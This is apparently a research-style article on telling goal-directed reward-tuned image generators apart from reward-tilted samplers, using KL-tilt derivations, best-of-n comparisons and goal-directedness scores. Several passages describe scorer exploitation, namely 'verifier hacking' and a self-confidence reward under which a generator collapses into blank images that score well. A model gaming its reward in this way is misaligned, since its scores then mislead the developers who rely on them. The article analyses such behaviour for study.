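# Behavioral tests for goals in reward-tuned image generators

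## Reward tuning and the two descriptions of a tuned generator

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, which start with random noise and remove it in stages until an image remains. Developers first train a base generator on a large collection of captioned images. Many then apply reward tuning, which is further training to raise the score that another program, the reward model, gives to the generator's pictures. The result is the tuned generator. The reward model is often a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input.

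A reward-tuned image generator may pursue high reward, or it may still be the base generator with its output probabilities shifted toward images that score well. Rising scores fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Most research on reward tuning has had different aims, such as better pictures and cheaper training, and its use of terms like "agent", "policy" and "strategy" can make the first description seem true by definition.

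### How a generator makes an image

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images and train a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. In each application, called a denoising step, the network takes the prompt, the step number and the current partial image, and predicts a slightly cleaner image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most popular samplers randomly draw the next partial image from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on that prediction, with a spread that depends only on the step number. Their generator took 50 steps and about 4 seconds per picture.

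Flow models follow a smoother path. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that many recent systems use. Training blends a real image with a sample of noise, in proportions 1 − t and t, and the network learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backward to t = 0. This path is deterministic, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of tuning methods, emphasizes that early denoising steps fix the overall structure and late ones refine the detail.

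### How reward tuning changes the generator

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual objective in general form:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ reference generator)

The KL term measures how far the tuned generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference, normally the base generator. The coefficient β sets how heavily tuning penalizes this movement relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the tuned generator closer to the reference.

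Ordinary reinforcement learning requires the probability of each output, but computing that exactly for a finished image from a diffusion model is impractical. In 2023, Black and colleagues avoided this problem with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats denoising as a Markov decision process. This is the standard formal model of a sequence of decisions, in which a policy maps each state to an action. An older approach, reward-weighted regression, treats the whole image as one action and retrains the generator on its own images, giving more weight to those that scored well.

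| | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt, the step number and the partial image |
| Action | The whole finished image | The next partial image |
| Reward | The image's score | Zero until the last step, then the image's score |

The gain from DDPO's finer division is that each action now comes from a simple Gaussian, whose probability is easy to compute. Training then runs in a loop. The generator makes a batch of images (256 in these experiments), the reward model scores them, and an update changes the network's weights. In the simplest variant the update follows the sum, over all steps, of

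∇ log p(next partial image | current partial image, prompt) × score of the finished image.

Black and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average score from its images' scores, so training made every step leading to an above-average image more probable and every step leading to a below-average one less probable. All 50 steps of an image received the same credit. The rewards included compressed file size, a predicted aesthetic rating, and the match between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. Their method, DDPO, beat reward-weighted regression in direct comparisons, and the style of the images changed along with the scores.

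The rewards along the 50 steps add up to the score of the finished image, so both columns of the table define the same objective. Black and colleagues preferred the many-step version because it makes the probabilities tractable. Calling a denoising step an "action" describes the arithmetic of the update but doesn't establish what the network is doing during that step.

Practice in 2026 mostly descends from this work. *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* (2025) generate a group of images for each prompt and reinforce each image according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Liu and colleagues count over 200 papers on this approach in their survey. Recent systems also use several rewards. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes separate experts for aesthetics, lettering, infographics and editing that were later merged into one model. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by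 Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined a reward model fitted to about 5 million human votes with checklists that a vision-language model answers.

### The sharpened sampler and the goal-directed generator

A sharpened sampler reweights the base generator's outputs toward high reward and does not represent or pursue anything further. Its exact form is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalized. A goal-directed generator produces features because they bring about some outcome, and would produce different features if those served the outcome better.

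Suppose a reward model scores portraits higher when they have evening light, and after tuning most portraits have it. If the tuned generator is a sharpened sampler, this happened because the base generator sometimes produced evening light and tuning raised its share. If the generator is goal-directed, it produces evening light because doing so brings about some outcome, and it would switch to noon light if that brought about the outcome better. The outcome could be the reward itself or anything else that went along with high reward during training.

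"Sharpening" has a narrower meaning in much of the work on language models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use it for tilting a model toward the responses that score highest on a measure of the model's own certainty, such as the log-probability it assigns to them. No outside reward model is involved. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen in a similar sense by raising the model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes likely texts likelier. A sharpened image sampler instead tilts toward images that the reward model scores highly, which may include ones the base generator rarely made.

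In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, some to maximize their own likelihood and others to maximize correct answers. Training on the model's own likelihood helped at first and then collapsed, while training on correctness was stable and did better. This is evidence against sharpening in the narrow sense, which relies only on the model's own likelihood. A tuned generator could still be a sharpened sampler, because that description includes tilting toward an outside reward, which Mittal and colleagues call "tilted sampling" and which was one of the procedures that performed well.

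Some writers use a still wider sense and ask whether reinforcement only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. *KARL* (2026) reports a search agent that, after reinforcement learning, scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. This is fair evidence of new ability, but whether a model has gained an ability doesn't show whether it has a goal. A generator could learn to draw something new without pursuing any outcome, or pursue an outcome using only skills it already had.

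### Goals, planning and reinforcement

Three ideas run together easily in this area: having a goal, planning, and having gone through reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement refers to how the network got its weights, and it need not treat denoising as a series of decisions. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tunes a generator using only finished images and their scores. The method adds fresh noise to each image and trains the network to remove it, much as in ordinary training, but the score determines how strongly the update pulls the network toward that image or pushes it away. It stores no sequence of steps. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions, it raised a generator's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Ban and colleagues use this method, as does *Mage-Flow* (2026), an image generation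 and editing model. Scores rise at least as well in these systems, even though they should lack a goal if treating each step as a decision were what gave a generator one.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a related argument, objecting to crediting new abilities to the label "reinforcement learning" when search, interaction or new information may have produced them. The same caution applies to goals. Black and colleagues hope for models that achieve "user-specified goals", which is an accurate phrase because the goals belong to the user, who has written them into the reward function. Whether the network itself has acquired a goal is a separate question.

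Planning means choosing an earlier step by working out its effect on a later result. A generator might have a goal without planning, if at every step it corrected the partial image toward one outcome. A generator might also plan without having a goal, though this is less obvious, and a small example from Karan and Du helps. Three two-letter texts have relative weights of 0.40 for *ab*, 0.25 for *ba* and 0.25 for *bb*. Under these weights, *b* is the better opening letter, at 0.50 against 0.40. If the weights are squared, *ab* gets 0.160, the two texts that start with *b* get 0.125 between them, and *a* becomes the better opening letter. The choice changes because of what can follow the opening letter, though the calculation uses only the model's own probabilities.

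Karan and Du describe this as an "implicit bias towards planning". The word "planning" fits fairly well, because their algorithm tries out continuations, keeping some and rejecting others. But a network could also have learned the right odds for each opening during training, and it would then not need to work anything out during generation. Reweighting finished images by reward similarly makes early denoising steps more common if they tend to lead to high-scoring images. A sharpened sampler should therefore also take first steps that are well suited to later ones.

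### Simulators and agents

*Decomposing Agency* points out that "agent" has no commonly accepted formal definition. One informal criterion it gives is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, by which something counts as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict.

A series of posts on the LessWrong forum, ending with *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of looking at language models. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* describes the agent lens, through which a model wants things and acts to get them. Through the tool lens, a model does what users ask. The simulator lens starts from how language models learn. A network that learns to predict human text comes to model the people and processes that produced it, and it can produce a character with strong desires without having those desires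 itself. The writers think prediction tends to yield simulators and reinforcement tends to yield agents, although *Simulators vs Agents*, the overview of the series, allows that real systems blend these properties in proportions that depend on their training.

The comparison was meant for language models, but it also applies to image generators. A base generator has learned to reproduce the range of pictures in its training data, which puts it near the simulator end. Reward tuning then adds reinforcement, so one might expect the generator to gain some agency.

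The series also offers, as an intuition, the more specific conjecture that agency grows with the gap between action and feedback. This gap includes the delay before the feedback arrives, the uncertainty in between, and the amount of inference needed to connect the two. When the gap is wide, a system does better if it plans far ahead and influences its surroundings, but planning helps little when feedback is immediate.

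For a single image, the gap between a step and its result is small in every respect. The delay was 50 steps in DDPO, and Flow-GRPO cuts it to 10 during training, though the generator takes 40 in use. No other agent acts between steps. Each new state is the partial image the generator has produced, and the only uncertainty is noise that the sampler adds. Linking a step to its result takes little inference, because a flow model can estimate the finished image from any partial one in a single pass. DenseGRPO, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, scores those estimates to give each step its own reward. The gap hardly exists in DiffusionNFT, because training doesn't use the steps that produced the image.

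In the LessWrong account, the use of reinforcement suggests that a tuned generator is an agent, but the narrow gap suggests that it isn't. The gap conjecture seems the better guide because it offers a reason why reinforcement should produce agents, and that reason barely applies to generating one picture. This initially favors the sharpened sampler description, but the argument is based only on how training works, not on measurements of any generator.

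### What a test has to show

An observation counts for one description against the other only if the two give it different probabilities. In odds form:

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation | goal-directed) / P(observation | sharpened)

Suppose someone puts the odds that a tuned generator is goal-directed, rather than a sharpened sampler, at 1 to 9. An observation with probability 0.6 if the generator is goal-directed and 0.2 if it is a sharpened sampler changes those odds to 1 to 3. An increase in average reward, however large, barely changes them, because its probability is close to 1 in both cases.

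Either description can be stretched to fit almost any result, so a tester applying this standard has to specify both precisely. A goal named after the fact can fit whatever the generator drew, so the tester has to name the outcome beforehand and say which features would serve it. The sharpened sampler needs a known base generator, a known reward and a value of β. Even then, a real tuned generator will not match the exact reweighting, because training stops early and networks only approximate their targets. This mismatch is likely under both descriptions, so it is weak evidence for a goal.

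A goal-directed generator and a sharpened sampler could return the same images, with the same frequencies, for every prompt used in training. Their definitions differ on what would happen if a favored feature stopped serving the outcome, a case that doesn't arise in ordinary training. Generating more images under the same conditions won't distinguish the two, so a test has to change something that training held fixed.

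## Comparing the tuned generator with a reweighted base generator

The most direct test needs only the base generator, the tuned generator and the reward model. A tester draws many images from the base generator for one prompt, scores them with the reward model, and either gives the high-scoring ones more weight or discards the low-scoring ones. The tester then compares how often each kind of image and each feature appears in this collection and in the tuned generator's output. If the tuned generator is a sharpened sampler, the frequencies should match, apart from training error. The goal-directed description makes no firm prediction, since it is also compatible with matching frequencies. The test is therefore most interesting if the tuned generator does something no reweighting can reproduce.

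### The distribution that tuning aims at

The usual tuning objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. Write p0(x) for the probability that the base generator makes image x, p(x) for the tuned generator's probability, and r(x) for the reward. The objective is then the sum over all images of

p(x) × [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p0(x))].

In the same symbols, the reward-tilted distribution is

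p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p0(x)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(x) in the objective, p0 cancels and leaves

objective = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned generator. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible tuned generator has p = p*.

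Korbak, Perez and Buckley proved this for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) obtains the same solution for generative models in general, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) derives it for diffusion models.

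Without the KL penalty, the best generator would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Because reward maximization alone fails in this way, and some methods that only match a target distribution work well, they attribute the success of KL-penalized training to distribution matching. They say that calling this training reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

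A small example shows how strongly β matters. Suppose for some prompt the base generator makes photos, paintings and cartoons, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

| | Photo | Painting | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Base generator | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Best of 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

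At β = 1 the three weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201. Dividing them by their sum, 1.346, gives the third row. Halving β squares the factors e and e³, which raises the share of cartoons to nearly three in four, compared with one in a hundred from the base generator. At β = 0.25 cartoons would make up more than 99%. The formula contains only the base frequencies, the scores and one constant, even when the tuned generator draws almost nothing but cartoons and can look single-minded.

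The ratio p*(x)/p0(x) depends only on the reward of image x, so a tester can check two things. The logarithm of the ratio should increase linearly with reward, with slope 1/β. Images with equal rewards should also keep their relative frequencies. For example, if oil paintings and watercolors both score 1 and the base generator makes twice as many oil paintings, the tuned generator should too. The tester can do the second check without knowing the effective value of β.

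Reweighting also requires more base images as β falls, because a few images end up with most of the weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 base images in the example are equivalent to about 320 equally weighted ones at β = 1 and about 19 at β = 0.5. If the tuned generator and the reweighted collection differ, a tester has to rule out that the collection was too small.

### Keeping the best of several images

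Selecting images is simpler than weighting them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) begins with the simplest version, which draws many starting noises at random, turns each into an image and keeps the images that a scorer rates highest. The generator's weights don't change, so the base generator could already make any image this procedure produces.

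Keeping the best of n images also reweights the base generator's outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio of the new density to the base density as n × F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the share of base outputs that score no higher than r. Like the tilt, this ratio depends only on the reward, so the check on equally scored images applies here too. The ratio can't exceed n, so if a tuned generator makes some kind of image 500 times as often as the base generator, best-of-100 sampling can't match that increase, regardless of how the tuned network works internally.

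Selection and tilting often give similar results. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under its assumptions about long sequences, that best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as n grows along with the length. But the two can differ a lot when there are few kinds of output. In the example, the best of ten draws is a photo only if all ten are photos, which has probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. It is a cartoon if at least one is a cartoon, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. That leaves 0.56 for paintings, whereas tilting with these rewards gives them at most about 0.19, whatever the value of β. A tester who compared the tuned generator only with best-of-n could therefore mistake an ordinary tilt for something selection can't explain.

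Matching the two procedures by their KL distance from the base generator can go wrong because the usual formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be inaccurate. For n = 10 it gives 1.40, but the exact value in the example is 0.90. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case with two possible outputs in which the gap between the formula and the exact value has no upper limit.

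Selection alone can also favor images that exploit the scorer. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) kept the best of 195 images and described "verifier hacking", in which the search overfits to the scorer's biases. For example, a search guided by an aesthetic scorer might favor an attractive picture that leaves out details from the prompt. Because this can happen without tuning, finding an exploit in a tuned generator's images isn't by itself evidence that the generator is more than a sharpened sampler.

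### A reward for every tuned generator

The formula for the tilt also runs backward. Take any tuned generator that can make the same images as the base generator, whatever its frequencies, and define

r(x) = β log(p(x)/p0(x)).

When exp(r(x)/β) equals p(x)/p0(x), Z equals 1 and the tilted distribution is p itself, so the generator is optimal for this reward. This follows by simple algebra from the solution that Korbak and colleagues give, and it is important for anyone who wants to infer a goal from images.

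The best-of-ten procedure shows why. It only makes ten draws and applies a filter, but at β = 1 its frequencies are exactly optimal for rewards of 0, 2.77 and 3.21 for photos, paintings and cartoons, which nobody chose. The untuned base generator is also optimal for a reward that gives every image the same score, and a generator damaged by a programming error would be optimal for some reward too. An observer can always supply a goal after the fact, and this is also a problem for formal scores of goal-directedness.

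With the rewards fixed beforehand at the original 0, 1 and 3, the best-of-ten frequencies fail the straight-line check badly, because the log ratio rises by 2.77 for the first point of reward and by only about 0.22 for each of the next two points.

The converse has one apparent exception, which is an image that the tuned generator makes but the base generator never could. For such an image, p0(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so no reweighting of the base generator with a finite reward could produce it. The best-known candidate is an image of a dolphin on a bicycle.

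### The dolphin on a bicycle

Black and colleagues tuned a generator with DDPO, their step-by-step method, on prompts that combined one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. They used the reward that compares each prompt with a vision-language model's description of the image, and the images came to match their prompts much better. Some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", had a success rate of zero before tuning. They argue that such a prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone, because there would have been no reward signal. They attribute the improvement to learning that carried over from other prompts.

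Selecting from the base generator's own dolphin images would presumably have failed here, at least with any ordinary number of draws, which makes this result more interesting than a rise in average reward. How much it shows depends first on how many images the reported zero is based on, which Black and colleagues don't say. If each draw succeeds with probability q, then n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, so zero successes in 100 draws are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

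A tilt can greatly raise even very small success rates. If every success scores higher than every failure by the same margin, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(margin/β). Raising a rate of 0.3% to 50% takes a margin of 5.8β, and raising one in a million to 50% takes 13.8β. Selection would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million image, which would take 32 days of computing at DDPO's 4 seconds per image. A tester with an ordinary computing budget would find no such images and could wrongly conclude that they were impossible.

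Strictly speaking, the base generator probably could have produced the cycling dolphin, because the sampler's Gaussian steps give some density to every point, however far from the center. The chance may be extremely small, but it isn't zero. The exception to the converse therefore hardly ever applies to a generator of this kind. It is much more useful to ask how large a reweighting the image would require, and whether the known reward and β could supply it, than to ask whether the base generator could make the image at all.

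Learning across prompts is more puzzling. The tilted distribution is calculated separately for each prompt, so an exact sharpened sampler for the dolphin prompt would depend only on the base generator's dolphin images and their scores. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes bears sit properly on bicycles can also change how it draws dolphins. That change could bring the dolphin images closer to their own tilted distribution, by raising the rate of successes that were too rare for training to find, or it could make them overshoot it. Distinguishing these two outcomes would require an estimate of the base success rate, which doesn't exist.

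The reward signal may also not have been entirely missing, because the score was a graded similarity and failed images could still score differently. A dolphin beside a bicycle presumably scored higher than a dolphin alone, and training compared each image's score with the average for its own prompt. Some improvement might therefore have come from the dolphin images themselves. Repeating the training twice, once with only the dolphin prompt and once with every animal except the dolphin, would test this directly.

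The goal-directed description also fits the result. A generator that produces features because they make pictures match their prompts should do so for dolphins too. But shared weights make improvement likely even without such a goal, so the result is about equally probable under both descriptions and barely changes the odds between them.

Researchers have run a similar comparison on language models, but to study ability rather than goals. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the tuned models' reasoning paths were already in the base models' sampling distribution, and that the range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees, arguing that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

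### How the tilt reaches each denoising step

The formula so far applies to finished images, but a generator works in steps, so we also need a tilt for partial images. For each partial image, let h be the average of exp(r/β) over the finished images that the base generator might make from it. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) calls h the "posterior tilt factor" and shows that the tilted process multiplies the base probability of each partial image by a factor proportional to its h.

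In the earlier example, suppose that after a few steps the base generator has reached either a sharp layout, with probability 0.9, or a loose one, with probability 0.1. The sharp layout ends as a photo 95% of the time and a painting 5%. The loose layout ends as a photo 45% of the time, a painting 45% and a cartoon 10%. These figures reproduce the base frequencies of 0.90 for photos, 0.09 for paintings and 0.01 for cartoons. At β = 1, h is 1.09 for the sharp layout and 3.68 for the loose one, so the tilted process reaches the loose layout with probability 0.27 instead of 0.10.

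This shift toward loose layouts comes from reweighting the finished images, though it looks like foresight. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for generators that add noise during sampling. The best correction at each step pushes the partial image in the direction that increases log h fastest, and the push is stronger where the step adds more noise. Every optimal step therefore already reflects the expected final reward, even in a sharpened sampler.

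### Ordinary reasons for missing the tilt

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also found that the obvious way of penalizing steps leads to the wrong distribution. The penalty measures how far each step departs from the base generator's step, given the starting noise, but training doesn't change the distribution of starting noise. If the noise already determines much of the image, tuning can only shift probability among the images that can be generated from each noise sample. They call this error the initial value function bias.

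If the starting noise, rather than an early step, decides between the sharp and loose layouts, tuning can no longer change their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it tilts within each layout separately. The biased result is 0.80 photos, 0.15 paintings and 0.05 cartoons, whereas the true tilt at β = 1 gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. In a flow model that adds no further noise, the starting noise determines the whole image, so this kind of tuning would have no effect.

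Their remedy is to train with a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image becomes independent of the starting noise. This removes the bias from the formula. They prove that, within the family of generators they consider, training must use this schedule for the tuned generator to follow the tilt whatever schedule is later used for sampling. In a one-dimensional demonstration, training with constant noise produced biased distributions, while training with the memoryless schedule converged to the tilt. After training, the generator can go back to sampling without added noise.

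Many tuned generators don't meet this condition. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe that most earlier methods for images largely ignored the base distribution and concentrated on the reward. Some newer methods deliberately give up the exact tilt. *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a noise-free version to converge faster and states that it doesn't sample exactly from the tilted distribution. The paper also corrects only the last few steps, which cut the time per update on one model from 345 seconds to 32.

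The common KL penalty is another source of mismatch. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, explain that it compares the two generators' denoising steps. With suitable weighting, this gives the KL distance between whole paths from noise to image, which is only an upper bound on the distance between finished images. The penalty can therefore rise when a generator reaches the same images by a different path. When they added a term that acts on the finished images, diversity rose by up to 29% and drift from the base generator fell by up to 12%, at the same reward. Two generators can thus get the same reward but produce noticeably different images because their training penalties differ. Such a difference is not evidence that they have different goals.

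The generator that learned to draw cycling dolphins is also a poor case for an exact comparison. Black and colleagues state, in a comparison with a rival method, that they used no KL penalty, and for their example images they hand-picked the last saved version before quality began to deteriorate. Stopping early keeps a generator near its base, but it doesn't define a value of β. A tester could still choose the β that best fits the tuned generator's average reward and then look for leftover differences, though some would be likely in any case.

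Before treating a difference between the tuned generator and the reweighted base generator as evidence of a goal, a tester has to rule out the noise schedule, the penalty, early stopping and shared weights as causes.

### Generators that could serve as controls

Real training misses its target for ordinary reasons, so the test needs a measure of how large those misses usually are. A generator trained to match the tilted distribution could serve as a control if its distance from that distribution can be measured. If a tuned generator differs from the reweighted base no more than the control does, the difference needs no explanation beyond ordinary training error.

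The cleanest controls are toy problems. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) breaks one large tilt into a series of small ones and checks the method on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a linear reward, where a formula gives the exact answer. A tester could run DDPO or any other tuning method on the same problem and measure its error directly. It is doubtful that errors in two dimensions resemble those in a large image generator, but a method that gets the tilt wrong on this simple problem is unlikely to get it right in a large generator.

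*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly targets the tilted distribution for full-sized images. The method trains a fast 4-step generator to imitate a slower teacher whose outputs have been reweighted by reward. One term in the training objective pulls the fast generator toward the teacher's distribution, and another raises the reward.

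Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was tuned for HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, and CLIPScore, which measures how well image and text match. HPSv2 rose to 0.321, against 0.281 for the teacher with 100 network evaluations per image, and CLIPScore rose from 0.294 to 0.316. Scores not used in training also improved. A predicted aesthetic rating rose from 5.57 to 5.96, and ImageReward, another preference score, rose from 1.08 to 1.30. On the larger FLUX.2 4B, GenEval, one of the training rewards, rose from 0.763 to 0.905, and lettering accuracy, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.613 to 0.686.

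These gains are useful because they show that unseen scores can improve in a generator whose stated target is a reweighted teacher. Without them, a tester might take such improvement as a sign that a generator cares about quality in general. The comparison is limited, though, because minimizing the distance to the tilt and maximizing reward minus a KL penalty are the same problem, by the derivation above, so the method's name doesn't guarantee a different kind of network. The scores Huang and colleagues report can't show how close the fast generator came to its target. Before using that generator as a control, a tester would have to draw images from the teacher, reweight them and compare them with the generator's. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), another method that aims at the tilt, would need the same check.

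Another kind of control removes the outside reward model. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, CVPR 2026) introduces SOLACE, which rewards a generator for its own confidence. It adds known noise to each generated image at several strengths and measures how accurately the generator recovers that noise. The smaller the error, the higher the reward. This is close to sharpening in the narrow sense used for language models.

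Tuned this way, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.65 to 0.71 on GenEval and from 0.61 to 0.67 on lettering. Scores that predict human preferences hardly changed. For example, PickScore went from 22.34 to 22.41 and HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278. A generator can therefore get better at counting, placing and spelling through a reward that doesn't measure any of them, which makes such improvements weaker evidence that it has a goal of making correct pictures.

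The weaker of SOLACE's two versions is the better control here because its reward is fixed. In that version, Kim and Cho scored images with the frozen base generator, so the tilted distribution is well defined. In the main version, the network being trained also supplies the confidence score, so the reward changes with every update and there is no fixed tilted distribution to compare with. With the frozen scorer, GenEval still rose to 0.69, but lettering stayed at 0.61, so the main version's improvement in lettering depended on the changing reward.

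The method can also fail in a way that resembles cheating. When Kim and Cho trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, or generated the training images without the usual guidance toward the prompt, the generator collapsed into producing blank or textureless pictures. Added noise is very easy to recover from such pictures, so they scored well and training made them more common. The method has no outside judge that the generator could have deceived.

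## Scoring how well a goal predicts the images

Some researchers have tried to calculate a number for goal-directedness from a system's behavior. Two of their proposals start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how well an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal. Neither was designed for image generators, so applying them requires deciding what counts as an action and which baseline the goal-based predictions have to outperform.

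### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A tester picks a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The tester then models a decision-maker who is after that utility but may be more or less competent. For each level of average utility, the model is the most random behavior that reaches it. In a single decision, this gives each option a probability proportional to

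exp(k × expected utility of the option),

where a larger k makes the better option more likely. The score is

MEG = max over k of the average of [log(model's probability for the observed choice) − log(1/number of options)].

The second logarithm is the score an observer would get by assuming uniformly random choice, so MEG measures how much the goal improves on that score. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

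In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires k = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random movement. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

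Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, even if it reverses the utility's sign, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score does depend on how easily random behavior would succeed. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid world, the optimal policy's score fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

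They also prove that a system always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect. This rules out some goals for a single-image generator. Its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory, so it scores zero for any property of the next image, unless a user's reaction to one image changes the next prompt. If nobody runs the reward model after training, the generator receives no reward, so it also scores zero for the goal of affecting the reward it receives. It can still score above zero for the reward its image would get if the reward model were run, since that depends on the prompt and the image.

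### Random pixels as the baseline

Suppose the decision is the whole finished image and the utility is its reward. A uniformly random choice is then an image of random pixels. A 512 by 512 color image has 786,432 color values with 256 levels each, so the maximum score is about 4.4 million nats. Nearly all possible images look like static. If the reward model rates recognizable pictures above static, the tuned generator gets a positive score, but so does the untuned base generator.

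Xu and Rivera (2024) had a similar difficulty with policies for small decision problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they call uniformly random policies "a very poor baseline" for highly coherent ones and suggest intermediate baselines. For a tuned image generator, the natural intermediate baseline is the base generator.

The base generator has to replace uniform choice both in the model of the decision-maker and in the term that the score subtracts. The model then gives image x a probability proportional to p0(x) exp(k r(x)), which is the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1/k. Dividing by p0(x) and taking logarithms gives

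adapted score = max over k of [k × average reward − log(average of exp(k × reward) over base images)],

where the first average is over the tuned generator's images. A tester can estimate both averages by sampling, without knowing the probability of any image.

The earlier example, with rewards of 0 for photos, 1 for paintings and 3 for cartoons, shows how much the baseline matters. To keep the numbers small, "uniform" here means that the three kinds of image are equally likely, rather than that the pixels are random.

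| Generator | Average reward | Score against uniform choice | Score against base generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Best of 10 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.28 | 2.84 |
| Cartoons only | 3.00 | 1.10 | 4.61 |

The base generator scores higher than either tilted version when the baseline is uniform choice. Uniform choice would give an average reward of 1.33, and the base generator's average is so far below this that it resembles the mouse running away from the cheese. Tuning for reward at β = 1 brings the average closer to 1.33 and so lowers the score. The result mostly reflects the base generator's preference for photos, which has nothing to do with the reward.

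When measured against the base generator, the score rises with the strength of the tilt. But a perfect sharpened sampler can get almost any score on this measure. At β = 0.25, it scores 4.57, nearly as high as a generator that draws only cartoons.

For a fixed base generator and reward, the adapted score depends only on the tuned generator's average reward. Best-of-ten sampling produces mostly paintings, while a tilt with the same average reward produces 59% photos, 19% paintings and 22% cartoons, yet both score 0.56. The score is therefore average reward expressed in different units, so it barely helps to separate the two descriptions.

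Surprisingly, the formula also favors the sharpened sampler. The KL distance between the tuned generator and the base generator equals the adapted score plus a remainder, which is the distance to the best-fitting tilt. Best-of-ten sampling, for example, has moved 0.90 nats from the base generator, and the reward accounts for 0.56 of them. An exact sharpened sampler has a remainder of zero, so by this measure no generator equally far from the base can be more goal-directed.

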